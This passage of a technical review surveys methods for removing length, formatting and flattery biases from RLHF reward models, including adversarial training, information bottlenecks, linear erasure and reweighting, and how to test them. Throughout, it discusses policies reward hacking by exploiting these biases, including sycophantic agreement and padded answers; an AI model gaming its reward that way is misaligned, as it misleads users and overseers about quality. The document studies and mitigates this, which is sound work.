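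When the researchers used the reward model to train a policy, also based on Llama 3.1 8B, the policy's average accuracy on nine benchmarks rose from 62.8% to 66.2%. Training with an openly available Skywork reward model instead gave 63.3%. About three quarters of the gain from 62.8% to 66.2% came from one trivia benchmark, where accuracy rose from 32.6% to 55.9%. On a set of difficult chat prompts, average answer length fell from 754 tokens to 679, and another language model preferred the new answers to the old ones 54.3% of the time.

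The flattery experiment added "Yes, you are right." to one response in a share of the training pairs, choosing the preferred response 70% of the time. The reward models were then tested on pairs where the phrase appeared in the worse response. When 80% of the training pairs had been altered, accuracy was 79.7% with ordinary training and 86.2% with DIR.

The formatting experiment added a small number of training pairs in which bold type or a list always won. The ordinary model preferred bold text 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5%, and DIR reduced these rates to 51.2% and 52.0%. With DIR, accuracy rose by 6.5 to 8.7 points in three of the four RewardBench categories but fell from 98.3% to 93.0% in the fourth. These differences may be partly noise, because a model trained without the added pairs did 4 to 8 points worse than the one trained with them, and it is hard to see why a few false labels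 would have helped.

Li and colleagues also gave one reward model two estimators, one for length and one for flattery. With 40% of pairs altered, accuracy on the flattery test was 82.6% with ordinary training, 88.6% when DIR targeted only flattery, and 84.4% when it targeted both. Targeting both therefore lost most of the gain, although it produced the best overall score on RM-Bench. With 80% of pairs altered, it kept most of the gain.

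### Matching distributions instead

An adversary can fall behind the encoder because it is itself a network in training. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, avoid this with a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. For two groups of responses, P and Q, it is

MMD = largest value of (average of f over P − average of f over Q)², over a fixed class of functions f

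The function f plays the adversary's role, but the best f can be calculated directly instead of trained. Wang and colleagues sort responses into bins by length and penalize the reward model whenever the distribution of rewards differs between bins. They compare either all responses together (the unconditional version) or preferred and rejected responses separately (the conditional version). The method still requires a labelled nuisance variable, and the penalty doesn't correct for any effect of length within a bin.

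They say the method tests a weaker property than the one they want, counterfactual invariance, which means that a response's reward would stay the same if only its length changed. Under their causal assumptions, a reward model with this property also gives rewards that are independent of length across the dataset. The reverse doesn't follow, so a model can pass the MMD test without being counterfactually invariant.

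In their flattery experiment, the preferred answer began with "Yes, you are right." 80% of the time. They trained policies on the resulting rewards and sampled 50 answers to each test prompt. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 answers contained the phrase for 92.7% of prompts. That share fell to 62.6% with the unconditional version and 19.8% with the conditional one. However, the user in these prompts proposes the correct answer, so agreeing was accurate. The results show that the policy relied less on a stock phrase, but they are little evidence of whether it would contradict a user who was wrong.

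### Compression without a named nuisance

InfoRM does without nuisance labels altogether. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, limit how much information of any kind can reach the reward. If X is the text, S the compressed representation and Y the preference label, the objective is

maximize I(S; Y) − β · I(X; S | Y)

The first term rewards information that predicts the preference, and the second penalizes any other information about the text. In practice, the encoder outputs an average and a spread for each number in S, and the reward model draws a random value from the distribution they define. A penalty pulls each distribution toward the same standard bell curve, and it is zero only when the number carries no information.

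This is difficult because a nuisance also predicts the preference. As a rough guide, treat each feature as a yes-or-no fact that S either keeps or drops. If the longer response wins 60% of the time, keeping length provides 0.020 units of information about the label and incurs a penalty of 0.673 before weighting by β. If the response with better content wins 80% of the time, keeping content provides 0.193 and incurs a penalty of 0.500. Any β between about 0.03 and 0.39 would then drop length and keep content, as desired. But the bottleneck selects features by how strongly they predict the preference, whether they are content or style. If a subtle factual error predicts the loser in only 55% of the pairs where it occurs, a bottleneck tight enough to exclude length would exclude the error first.

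The results fit this picture reasonably well. In DIR's flattery test, where the planted phrase was a weak predictor, InfoRM scored 84.0% without the phrase being identified in advance, compared with 79.7% for ordinary training and 86.2% for DIR. Miao and colleagues report that policies trained with InfoRM wrote substantially shorter answers than those trained with an ordinary reward model. Across four base models, InfoRM raised accuracy by 1.2 to 3.8 points on RewardBench but by only 0.4 to 1.2 points on RM-Bench, which tests style bias more directly.

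The compressed representation was also useful during policy training. In it, responses that GPT-4 flagged as reward hacking, such as repetitive or overly cautious ones, lay far from the starting model's responses. In an ordinary reward model's representation, distance was not a reliable sign of reward hacking. Penalizing this distance in the compressed representation during training improved results further.

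### The cost of removing a correlated feature

Suppose an evaluator judges 100 long answers and 100 short ones, and 70 of the long answers are complete, compared with 30 of the short ones. If the evaluator approves every complete answer and rejects the rest, anyone who sees only the verdicts can guess that approved answers are long and rejected ones are short, and be right 70% of the time.

The verdict is independent of length only if the evaluator approves the same share of both groups. The table shows the least harmful way to approve half of each.

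| Answers | Approved by a perfect judge of completeness | Approved when the verdict is independent of length |
|---|---|---|
| Long and complete (70) | 70 | 50 |
| Long and incomplete (30) | 0 | 0 |
| Short and complete (30) | 30 | 30 |
| Short and incomplete (70) | 0 | 20 |

The second evaluator makes 40 mistakes in 200, and no rule independent of length can make fewer. It approves every short complete answer but only 71% of the long complete ones. Fein and colleagues' standard for maths is that length should not matter when correctness is held fixed, and by that standard the correction introduced a bias that the perfect judge did not have.

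The same problem affects representations. If completeness is fully readable from the representation, a classifier can predict length with 70% accuracy from completeness alone. So if an adversary truly can't beat 50%, the representation has also lost some information about completeness.

Matching within groups avoids this problem in principle, because the perfect judge treats long and short answers alike within both the complete and the incomplete group. Conditional MMD does something similar, using the preference label in place of completeness. So does DIR, because its estimator always receives the winner's representation minus the loser's. But the label is an imperfect substitute. When annotators reward both length and content, short winners tend to have better content than long ones, so hiding length still removes some information about content.

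Wang and colleagues found that even conditional matching can reduce accuracy. They trained models to classify film reviews as positive or negative, using data in which every positive review mentioned a particular concept, such as music. On reviews that mentioned music, the conditional version reduced a measure of bias from 13.5 to 2.9, but accuracy fell from 74.0% to 55.7%. The unconditional version reduced the bias only to 9.5 but raised accuracy to 88.4%. They don't explain this trade-off.

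In DIR, raising λ from 1 to 10 increased accuracy on RM-Bench's Hard split, where the wrong answer has the richer style, from 47.9% to 64.4%. But accuracy fell from 88.9% to 74.9% on the Easy split, and from 73.6% to 71.3% on the Normal split, where style can't help. The average over the three splits stayed at about 70%, while accuracy on RewardBench dropped significantly. Li and colleagues used λ = 1 for their main experiments.

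## Deleting style features from a trained reward model

Adversarial training changes a reward model while it is still learning. But many developers start with a finished model that someone else has released, and they may lack the data or computing power to retrain it. Four methods from 2026 avoid retraining. They find the part of the model's internal representation that carries a nuisance feature, such as length or bold type, and suppress that part whenever the model scores a response.

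### Projecting out a direction

A reward model's last layer, the reward head, multiplies the numbers in the representation h by weights w and adds up the results, so the reward is w·h. Suppose h shifts along some direction p as responses get longer, where p is a vector of length 1. Engineers can delete that direction with

h_new = h − α(p·h)p

The product p·h measures how far h extends along p. The coefficient α sets how much of that component to remove, and α = 1 removes all of it.

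For example, suppose the first of two numbers stands for correctness and the second for length, and both have a weight of 1. If the short autumn answer is (3, 1) and the long, wrong one is (1, 4), their rewards are 4 and 5, so the wrong answer wins. Deleting the length direction, p = (0, 1), leaves (3, 0) and (1, 0), so the short answer wins by 3 to 1.

Now suppose the engineers estimated p from examples in which the longer answers were also more correct, and got (0.6, 0.8). Deleting p from every representation gives the same scores as deleting it from the weights, which become

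(1, 1) − 1.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.16, −0.12)

The short answer still scores higher, 0.36 to −0.32. But deleting a slightly wrong direction has cut the weight on correctness by 84% and reversed the length bias, so that length now counts against a response.

### What linear erasure guarantees

The simplest way to find p is to subtract the average representation of one group of responses from that of another, such as concise answers from verbose ones. Deleting this direction makes the two averages equal, so a linear classifier can learn nothing about the feature from the edited representations of those responses. *LEACE* (2023) calls this property linear guardedness. Its method achieves it with the smallest average squared change to the representation of any edit that combines a linear map with a constant shift.

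As with linear adversaries, the guarantee doesn't rule out a nonlinear model recovering the deleted feature, a limit that *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) also points out. It also doesn't cover linear probes restricted to one group of answers. If length raises an activation among good answers and lowers it among bad ones, the activation's overall average can be the same for long and short answers, while a linear probe that looks only at good answers predicts length easily. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) tests for both kinds of leakage and warns against reading its linear results as complete removal.

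*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) proves that, under certain assumptions, the predictions of a two-way classifier cannot leak the erased feature. With three or more classes, the predictions can reveal it completely. An evaluator that assigns one of five grades is closer to the second case. The linear guarantee offers little protection for edits to early layers, because every later layer can use the edited representation nonlinearly.

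### Four methods

| Method | How it finds the nuisance | What it suppresses | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SteerRM* | 500 answers with and without Markdown | Ten sparse-autoencoder features | First ten layers |
| CIRM, by Shinoda and colleagues | Correlation of neurons with five style cues | About 1,900 or 21,500 neurons | Mostly early layers |
| Mechanistic reward shaping, by Fein and colleagues | Difference between group averages | One or a few directions per bias | Final representation |
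| BiasReducer, by Liu and colleagues | Natural style differences and controlled rewrites | Up to four directions | Reward head |

*SteerRM* uses autoencoders that other researchers had already trained on the underlying language model. These split each layer's representation into 131,072 features, few of which are active at once. *SteerRM* looks for features that respond more strongly to the Markdown version of an answer consistently across pairs. During scoring, it sets the top ten to zero, rebuilds the representation from the remaining features and passes it to the next layer.

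Across six Llama-based reward models, average accuracy on RM-Bench rose by 7.3 points on the Hard split but fell by 5.1 points on the Easy split and 1.0 on the Normal split. Rebuilding the representation also introduces errors, which changed rewards by 0.65 to 1.14 points on average, depending on the layer, even when no features were deleted. The deleted features may therefore not account for all of the change in accuracy.

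Shinoda and colleagues measured five cues in ordinary responses (length, paragraph breaks, overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold type) and found the neurons most strongly correlated with each. With their method, CIRM, accuracy on the Hard split rose from 45.7% to 47.6% for GRM, a small Gemma-based model, and fell from 49.8% to 49.0% for FsfairX. They emphasise that CIRM avoids the trade-offs of a length penalty, but on these benchmarks that is partly because it has so little effect. On RewardBench, FsfairX went from 86.7% to 86.8% with CIRM and to 89.7% with a plain length penalty.

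They also used the edited models to label preference data for training policies. With FsfairX's labels, a Llama policy's win rate rose from 49.7% to 51.2%. But the edited FsfairX favoured the more heavily styled response slightly more often than before on four of the five cues, so reduced style bias can't easily explain the improvement. The autumn pair, where the edit reversed the verdict, looks like a favourable example.

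Fein and colleagues delete the difference between the average representations of verbose and concise solutions. The table shows how often each reward model ranked a correct maths solution above a wrong one, before and after the deletion, and its accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general benchmark.

| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Verbose correct solution | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
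| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% | 26.4% → 24.2% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% | 69.8% → 69.0% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% | 85.4% → 85.4% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% | 79.8% → 77.9% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% | 89.4% → 89.5% |

The same procedure removed DeBERTa's bonus for verbosity and most of the opposite penalty in three of the four newer models, with little loss of general accuracy. Removing the bonus also showed that DeBERTa had almost no ability to judge these solutions. When the reward models chose the best of 64 solutions, the procedure raised average accuracy only from 62.1% to 62.8%, and nearly all of the gain came from DeBERTa.

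### Editing the reward head

BiasReducer starts with an encoder that Liu and colleagues train so that selected outputs track named attributes, such as length or confidence. For each attribute they calculate C, the covariance between that output and the representation across ordinary responses. They then edit the weights of the reward head:

w_new = w − λ(w·C / C·C)C

At λ = 1, the edited reward no longer covaries with the attribute as the encoder measures it. This edit is closely related to mechanistic reward shaping. With a linear head, editing the weights gives the same scores as editing the final representation, and for a yes-or-no attribute, C points along the difference between the two group averages. The two methods differ in which responses they use to find the direction.

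Detecting an attribute isn't enough to choose a good direction. Liu and colleagues also tried the direction along which the decoder uses that output to rebuild the representation. This improved Hard-split accuracy by only 0.5 points, compared with 6.2 for C. The covariance between reward and attribute is w·C, so an edit along another direction can leave most of that covariance unchanged.

For each attribute, they choose the λ that changes rewards most while lowering accuracy on held-out preference data by at most two points. For a new dataset, they rank the available edits using unlabelled responses and combine up to four. Average accuracy rose by 8.3 points on the Hard split, by 6.9 points on a benchmark of seven superficial biases, and from 32.8% to 50.8% on the pairs where people preferred the shorter response.

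All three tests focus on cases where style misleads, so a method that overcorrects could still score well. The two-point limit is the main safeguard against this, and it seems to matter. For one 8-billion-parameter model, an edit with λ fixed at 1 raised Hard accuracy by 22.8 points, while the edit chosen under the limit raised it by 9.2. Because C comes from ordinary responses, the edit also reduces the weight on any completeness that correlates with length.

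Policies trained with the edited reward wrote shorter answers of similar or better quality than those trained with the original reward. The small Qwen model averaged 285 words per answer instead of 331, and its quality rating was 4.53 instead of 4.29. A small Llama model averaged 291 words instead of 318, at almost the same quality. Each comparison used only 100 test prompts, and a policy can still learn to exploit some other bias.

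### Do contrast pairs isolate style?

A contrast pair presents the same content in two ways, so any difference in the model's representation should come from presentation. *SteerRM* comes closest to this ideal. GPT-4.1 mini wrote an answer in Markdown and then removed the markup, and the researchers checked 50 pairs by hand. But in the printed example, the plain version also lost the words of a heading, "Planning Tips". That loss is trivial here, but headings and code blocks can carry meaning in a long technical answer.

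To get verbose solutions, Fein and colleagues prompt the model to "Add more explanation, detail each step thoroughly, and include additional context." The resulting direction therefore separates solutions by how much they explain as well as by how long they are. If the same prompt were applied to the short autumn answer, the model might add that the yellow pigments were in the leaf all summer. Deleting the direction would then reduce any credit the reward model gives for explaining this.

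That matters little for school maths if only the final answer counts, but it would matter if the evaluator were judging explanations for a student. Engineers could test for the problem by building a second direction from solutions padded only with repetition. If deleting it removed the bias just as well, they could keep the explanation direction in the model. If only deleting the explanation direction worked, then what they called length bias was partly a response to added detail.

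Liu and colleagues try to correct for imperfect pairs. For some attributes, they subtract the effect of a matched control rewrite. They also reserve one encoder output for changes common to all the rewrites, such as the rewriting model's habits, and never use that output for an edit. Neither step would remove a content change that always accompanies the attribute, such as the extra explanation in a lengthened answer.

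The opposite design holds style fixed and varies the content. In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini insert faults such as fake authority into legal answers while keeping their length and structure. They calculated directions from pairs in which the reward model preferred the faulty answer, then removed those directions from the reward head. Accuracy on the targeted faults rose by an average of 21.1 points across eight reward models. But one model's accuracy on the maths part of the Hard split dropped from 36.2% to 28.9%, even though its chat accuracy doubled. The directions learned from legal writing evidently overlapped with something the model used to judge maths.

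### Why direct suppression failed

*SteerRM* also tested a simpler deletion without the autoencoders. At each layer, it subtracted the average difference between Markdown and plain representations from every response's representation. Overall accuracy on RM-Bench fell from 66–71% to 48–60%. The paper concludes that style and content share dimensions, so subtracting one removes some of the other.

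The experiment is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Unlike a projection, subtracting a fixed vector takes as much from a plain answer as from one full of bold type. Subtracting it from the final representation would lower every reward by the same amount and leave the rankings unchanged, so the damage must come from how later layers respond to the shift. Each layer also builds on the output of the one before, so subtracting the full difference at every layer probably removes much of the same signal several times.

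Two of the six models seem overcorrected. One Skywork model scored 20.8% on the Easy split and 81.5% on the Hard split, which means it had acquired a strong preference for plain text. Most of the others scored close to chance on all three splits.

Other results in the paper are better evidence of overlap. One of the formatting features responds to Markdown headings and code blocks, but its strongest examples are software instructions, so deleting it could affect how the model judges answers about code. The experimenters also tried deleting the Skywork model's ten features from Tulu, another Llama-based reward model. Tulu's accuracy fell from 91.9% to 54.2% on the Easy split and from 73.8% to 63.4% on the Normal split. When they instead deleted features chosen for Tulu itself, Normal accuracy barely changed, at 73.6%. A feature that mostly reflects style in one reward model can thus help another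 judge answers correctly.

### Biases that reversed, grew or resisted

Deletion can overshoot and reverse a bias, even at the standard strength. Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers and measured how much less often reward models preferred them to wrong ones. Deleting a hedging direction cut this penalty from at least 22.6 points to under two in all four newer models. In DeBERTa, the penalty went from 9.4 points to −3.6, meaning that the model now preferred correct answers more often when they were hedged.

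Deleting the length direction increased length bias in one case. On RewardBench 2, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.611 to 0.067 for DeBERTa, but rose from 0.369 to 0.441 for the AllenAI model. That model penalised verbose maths solutions but generally scored longer responses higher. Deleting a direction found in maths removed the penalty and strengthened the general link between length and score. Fein and colleagues regard this as the right correction for a model that had been trained too hard against length. The result could also mean that length in maths and length in chat are different features.

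Deletion did not remove sycophancy. The researchers added a suggested answer to the user's question and deleted the direction that separates agreement from disagreement. On multiple-choice maths, when the AllenAI model's own choice was wrong, the deletion reduced how often it accepted a correct suggestion from 96.3% to 27.6%. When its own choice was right, the deletion increased how often it accepted a wrong suggestion from 75.6% to 88.7%.

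Agreement with a correct user and agreement with a mistaken one look similar in these representations. A linear classifier separated them with scores between 0.49 and 0.77 across the five models, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Deleting a single direction could not remove agreement with mistaken users and keep agreement with correct ones. Verbose and concise solutions were easier to tell apart, and the classifier separated them almost perfectly in the four newer models. After the researchers deleted the direction it used, its score fell to 0.509 in the AllenAI model but only to 0.770 in the smallest Skywork model, which must encode verbosity along several directions.

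### When to delete and when to train a blinded component

Deletion suits developers who have the weights of a finished reward model, can identify the unwanted style, and can create examples of it when needed. It needs little data: *SteerRM* worked with 100 pairs, though with 50 it chose worse features and lost 3.9 points of overall accuracy. Developers can also adjust the strength of the edit afterwards or undo it.

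Projection is also the better choice for a model that already penalises length. If longer responses usually win in the preference data, a blinded component will learn to favour length and push the main evaluator further against it. Projection removes the length direction whether the model rewards or penalises length.

A blinded component is a better choice than editing the reward head when developers can't list the nuisance features in advance, provided the removal step hides the content. It is also safer when a feature matters for some prompts, because an edit to the head applies to every prompt. Editing the head leaves length in the representation, which is a risk if developers plan further fine-tuning.

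Nobody has yet tested deletion and blinding on the same reward model. The four papers compare deletion with length penalties, regression or fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues found that BiasReducer beat fine-tuning with responses to unrelated prompts, by 4.1 points on the Hard split.

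## How to tell whether the separation worked

Engineers can test both the blinded component, before they discard it, and the evaluator they keep. They should test the component first, because if it has picked up content, an evaluator trained against it has already lost content. Both tests normally use a fixed set of responses, which is a serious limit once a policy trains against the corrected score.

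### Testing the blinded component

Suppose the longer response wins 62% of the time in some dataset, and engineers train a component on shuffled text. For comparison, they train a small model that receives only named style features, such as word count, bold marks and bullets, and it predicts 62% of held-out preferences. The table shows four hypothetical results for the component.

| What the component learned | Accuracy on ordinary pairs | Prefers the correct answer when style is equal | Probability it gives the longer answer when content is equal |
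|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 62% | 50% | 0.62 |
| Nothing | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |
| Length and some content | 68% | 65% | 0.62 |
| Length and an apologetic tone | 68% | 50% | 0.62 |

A component that scores well below the named features has lost some of the nuisance information, or it trained badly. A component that matches them may still have learned something different, since 62% could also come from half the length signal plus a little content. Comparing the two models' predictions pair by pair would help distinguish these cases. A component that scores higher uses information the named features leave out, but accuracy alone doesn't show what that information is. This was the case for the largest noisy expert of Shen and colleagues.

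When two answers have equal style, the component should pick the one with better content about half the time. A semantic corruption may still let it guess content from length, and matching the answers' lengths prevents this. With 400 pairs, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points, so 65% is a clear failure and 53% is not. Passing is weak evidence by itself, because a component that receives pure noise would also pass, and one that prefers true answers in chemistry and false ones in history could average 50%.

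Pairs of answers with equal content but different lengths test whether the blinded component has learned to use length. Engineers should check the probability it gives the longer answer rather than how often it picks that answer, because even a good component will pick it nearly every time. If the component gives the longer answer 0.90 when the data justify 0.62, a fully trained product of experts would leave the main evaluator giving that answer only 0.15, a strong bias toward brevity. If length predicts the label in the training data, a probability of 0.50 means that removing the content also removed the length information. These pairs test only length, so bold type and flattery need their own pairs.

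### Leaked content or an unnamed nuisance

The last two rows of the table both exceed the named features by six points. Pairs with equal style distinguish these rows only if the pairs also match in tone, and people can't deliberately match a feature they haven't thought of.

Editing a single fact avoids this problem. For example, replacing "chlorophyll" in the short autumn answer with the name of an invented hormone makes the answer false but keeps its length, layout and tone, along with any other style feature nobody listed. A component that still prefers the true version must be using content.

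The edit itself can be detectable, though, because an invented name is also a rare word. Engineers should therefore corrupt some true answers and repair some false ones. In both cases, a component that uses content will score the true version higher, while one that only detects editing will score the original higher.

This shows whether content leaks, but not how much of the surplus the leak explains. To estimate that, engineers can have experts check the answers in 1,000 ordinary pairs. Suppose the experts find that one answer is wrong in 400 pairs and both are right in the other 600.

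| Hypothetical accuracy | Both answers right (600) | One answer wrong (400) | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named features | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| Component that leaks correctness | 62% | 77% | 68% |
| Component with an unnamed nuisance | 68% | 68% | 68% |

Correctness can't help when both answers are right, so a surplus on those pairs points to a nuisance or to some other kind of content, such as completeness. A surplus only on the other 400 pairs suggests leakage, but it could still come from tone if wrong answers tend to sound different, so the edited pairs are needed too.

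### Testing the corrected evaluator on rewrites

Style-only rewrites can also show whether the corrected evaluator still rewards style. People sometimes prefer the restyled version for good reasons, so the evaluator should not always be indifferent to the change. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore collected human judgements on 100 rewritten pairs for each of five features: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They used the majority vote of three people for each pair.

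The skew rate is how often a model prefers the version with more of the feature, and the miscalibration rate is how often its choice conflicts with the human majority. Matching the human skew rate isn't enough. If people and a model each prefer the longer version in 60% of pairs, but for unrelated reasons, they will still disagree on 48% of pairs. Reward models showed this pattern with sycophancy, where their skew rate was close to the human rate but their miscalibration rate was substantial.

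Averaged over the five features, models disagreed with the majority in 39.4% of cases. Fine-tuning on extra pairs in which the restyled answer always lost reduced this to 32.5%. It also halved the average gap between model and human skew, from 20.5 to 10.0 points, so skew alone would considerably overstate the improvement.

A rewrite also changes more than its target. When a language model restyles an answer, the new version has the model's writing habits, which the original lacks. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore have the model add the feature and then remove it again, and they compare the two rewritten versions.

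Like the contrast pairs used to locate style, these pairs can still differ in content, because changing the feature can also change what the answer says. In the illustration of verbosity, the long version of an answer about exercise adds jogging, cycling and 30 minutes a day, and someone could reasonably prefer it for that advice. The human baseline helps because people should also reward a useful addition, but it doesn't show which part of the rewrite they liked.

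### When style and quality disagree

In RM-Bench, style favours the better answer on the Easy split and the worse one on the Hard split, while on the Normal split the styles match. A correction should lower Easy accuracy toward the Normal level and raise Hard accuracy. Some loss on Easy is therefore expected, but a loss on Normal is more worrying.

Wang and colleagues, in *Patterning in Practice* (September 2026), show why these averages need breaking down. They debias a reward model by changing how much each training pair counts:

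1. They train an ordinary reward model and sample many slightly altered versions of its weights.
2. Across those versions, they measure whether the loss on each training pair rises and falls with the losses on Easy, Normal and Hard. The resulting numbers are called susceptibilities. If a pair's loss moves with the Hard loss, giving that pair more weight should lower the Hard loss.
3. They calculate the smallest reweighting that should produce the changes they want, then retrain.

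The weight of pair j is

ρ_j = 1 + α(χ⁺ dμ)_j

where χ is the table of susceptibilities, χ⁺ its pseudo-inverse (the closest thing to an inverse for a table that isn't square), and dμ the desired changes in the losses. They set dμ to (2, −1, −2) for Easy, Normal and Hard, so they deliberately ask for worse performance on Easy. The constant α sets the strength. About 5% of the weights came out negative, and for those pairs they swapped the winner and the loser.

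| Accuracy before → after | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| All domains | 87.6% → 73.6% | 70.6% → 69.1% | 42.4% → 56.6% |
| Chat | 90.5% → 65.5% | 73.2% → 74.3% | 29.9% → 65.9% |
| Code | 73.0% → 73.2% | 52.2% → 52.9% | 29.1% → 29.4% |
| Requests that deserve an answer | 96.3% → 52.2% | 92.2% → 75.4% | 74.9% → 89.1% |

The results vary widely by category, although the overall row looks like a moderate success. The method nearly eliminated the bias in chat but had no effect in code. For requests that sound risky but that a model should answer, shown in the last row, the bias reversed, and accuracy fell by 17 points even when style was equal.

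The researchers traced much of this damage to 2,112 training pairs in which a short refusal had lost to an answer at least twice as long. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset. Resetting their weights to 1 reduced the Easy loss on these requests from 44.1 points to 13.3 and the Normal loss from 16.8 to 4.5, while preserving the overall gain on Hard. A blinded component that had learned length would reduce the weight of the same pairs, since length alone predicts the winner.

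A finer target, with separate losses for each domain, avoided the collapse and raised Hard accuracy by 10.2 points. But it lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 4.3 points, compared with 1.4 for the simpler target. The weights also worked on other Gemma 2 models, raising Hard accuracy by 16.0 points at 2 billion parameters and 13.6 at 27 billion. The gain on Llama 3.1 8B was only 2.8 points. Reusing the weights avoids repeating the susceptibility calculation, which took about 2,000 GPU-hours.

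The researchers used RM-Bench as both the target and the main test, and they consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings. Their main results also come from fixed benchmarks, not from policies trained on the new scores.

### Six outcomes after policy training

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth and colleagues compare a policy trained on the original reward with one trained on the corrected reward. They ask whether true quality changed, and whether any nuisance changed besides the one the correction targeted.

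| True quality | No other nuisance changed | Another nuisance changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stayed the same | Silent non-operation | Neutral substitution |
| Fell | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Another category covers corrections that work or fail depending on the audit set used to build them. For example, a length correction may work when fitted to human labels but fail when fitted to AI labels.

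The right-hand column includes changes in either direction, so it covers more than the word "substitution" suggests. For example, a length correction that also made the policy less sycophantic would belong there.

### Why audit scores cannot separate them

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on the audit distribution can reliably distinguish between successful mitigation, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection. This holds even when the score is computed using the true quality of every response.

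The proof uses an artificial case in which three numbers, called length, confidence and quality, describe each response. The true reward is quality alone, while the learned reward is the sum of all three. The correction subtracts length, leaving confidence plus quality. The three numbers are unrelated in the audit set.

Policy training usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The ideal result is

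trained probability ∝ starting probability × e^(reward/β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. If the starting policy's responses follow a bell curve, training shifts the average of each feature by its covariance with the reward, divided by β. Removing length from the reward therefore has these effects:

change in average confidence = −cov(length, confidence) / β

change in average quality = −cov(length, quality) / β

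Both covariances describe the starting policy's responses, not the audit set. The table takes β = 1 and four possible starting policies.

| cov(length, confidence) | cov(length, quality) | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
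| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The rows differ only in the starting policy. They share the same audit set, both versions of the reward and the true reward, so every audit score is the same. If the starting policy's longer answers tend to be better, removing the length bonus lowers quality. Confidence falls in the two middle rows, but it would rise if its covariance with length had the opposite sign, and the argument would still hold.

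The proof requires an audit set that differs from the starting policy's responses. If the audit responses come from that policy, engineers can reweight them by e^(reward/β) to estimate what training would do. The estimate becomes unreliable when the trained policy writes things the starting policy rarely wrote.

The theorem shows that audit scores can fail but not how often they do, so it doesn't make them worthless. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study of ten reward models in which benchmark accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with results when the reward model picked the best of several answers, and 0.61 with results after reinforcement learning. Those correlations are high enough to help choose between reward models but too low to certify one.

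Ranking accuracy also doesn't measure the scale of the rewards. Halving every reward leaves all rankings unchanged, but the policy then trains as though the penalty for moving away from the reference model had doubled. A correction that shrinks the scores can therefore change the policy for reasons unrelated to bias.

### A length penalty that damaged factual accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues looked for substitution by training Llama 3.2 3B against a Skywork reward model and subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward per 100 tokens. They ran each setting four times. Afterwards they asked the model trivia questions and had it state how likely its answer was to be right.

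| Measure | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Trivia accuracy | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong (0.5 is guessing) | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

Without the penalty, trivia accuracy and confidence stayed about where they had been before training, so the penalty caused the damage. Anyone who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have judged the penalty a success. Sycophancy did not change significantly.

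The cause of the drop in accuracy is less certain than the drop itself. Lamparth and colleagues argue that a length penalty discourages hedging and that reward models score confident answers higher, so the policy shifted from exploiting length to exploiting confidence. But stated confidence rose by only four points, while accuracy fell by 15, widening the gap between them from 24 points to 43. They did not test whether the reward for confidence drove the change, or whether the policy refused more questions. The trivia result at the highest penalty is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 29% to 52%, but it is still clearly worse than without the penalty, at least for this one policy and reward model.

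### Two published corrections under selection

The same paper tests two existing methods by having reward models pick the best of 64 answers. One is a calibration that Huang and co-workers published in 2025, which fits a curve of reward against length and subtracts it. The other is the projection of Fein and colleagues. (Fein and Lamparth are authors of both that paper and this one.)

On AlpacaEval, a set of chat prompts, the calibration reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. These correlations pool answers to different prompts, but selection compares only answers to the same prompt. The next table gives the correlation within prompts and the length-adjusted win rate against selection by the uncorrected model.

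| Reward model | Correlation, uncorrected | Calibrated | Projected | Win rate, calibrated | Win rate, projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

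Calibration made the within-prompt correlation stronger for three of the five models, even though the pooled correlation was close to zero. It also lowered the AllenAI model's accuracy on school maths from 71.5% to 67.9%. Projection did better in four cases.

Most of these effects are small, and the within-prompt correlation doesn't predict them well either. After calibration, the smallest Skywork model had the strongest bias against length, yet its choices improved. Projection brought the AllenAI model's correlation almost to zero, but its choices got worse. Measuring the correlation within prompts is better than pooling, but engineers still have to check the selected answers.

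### What would count as success

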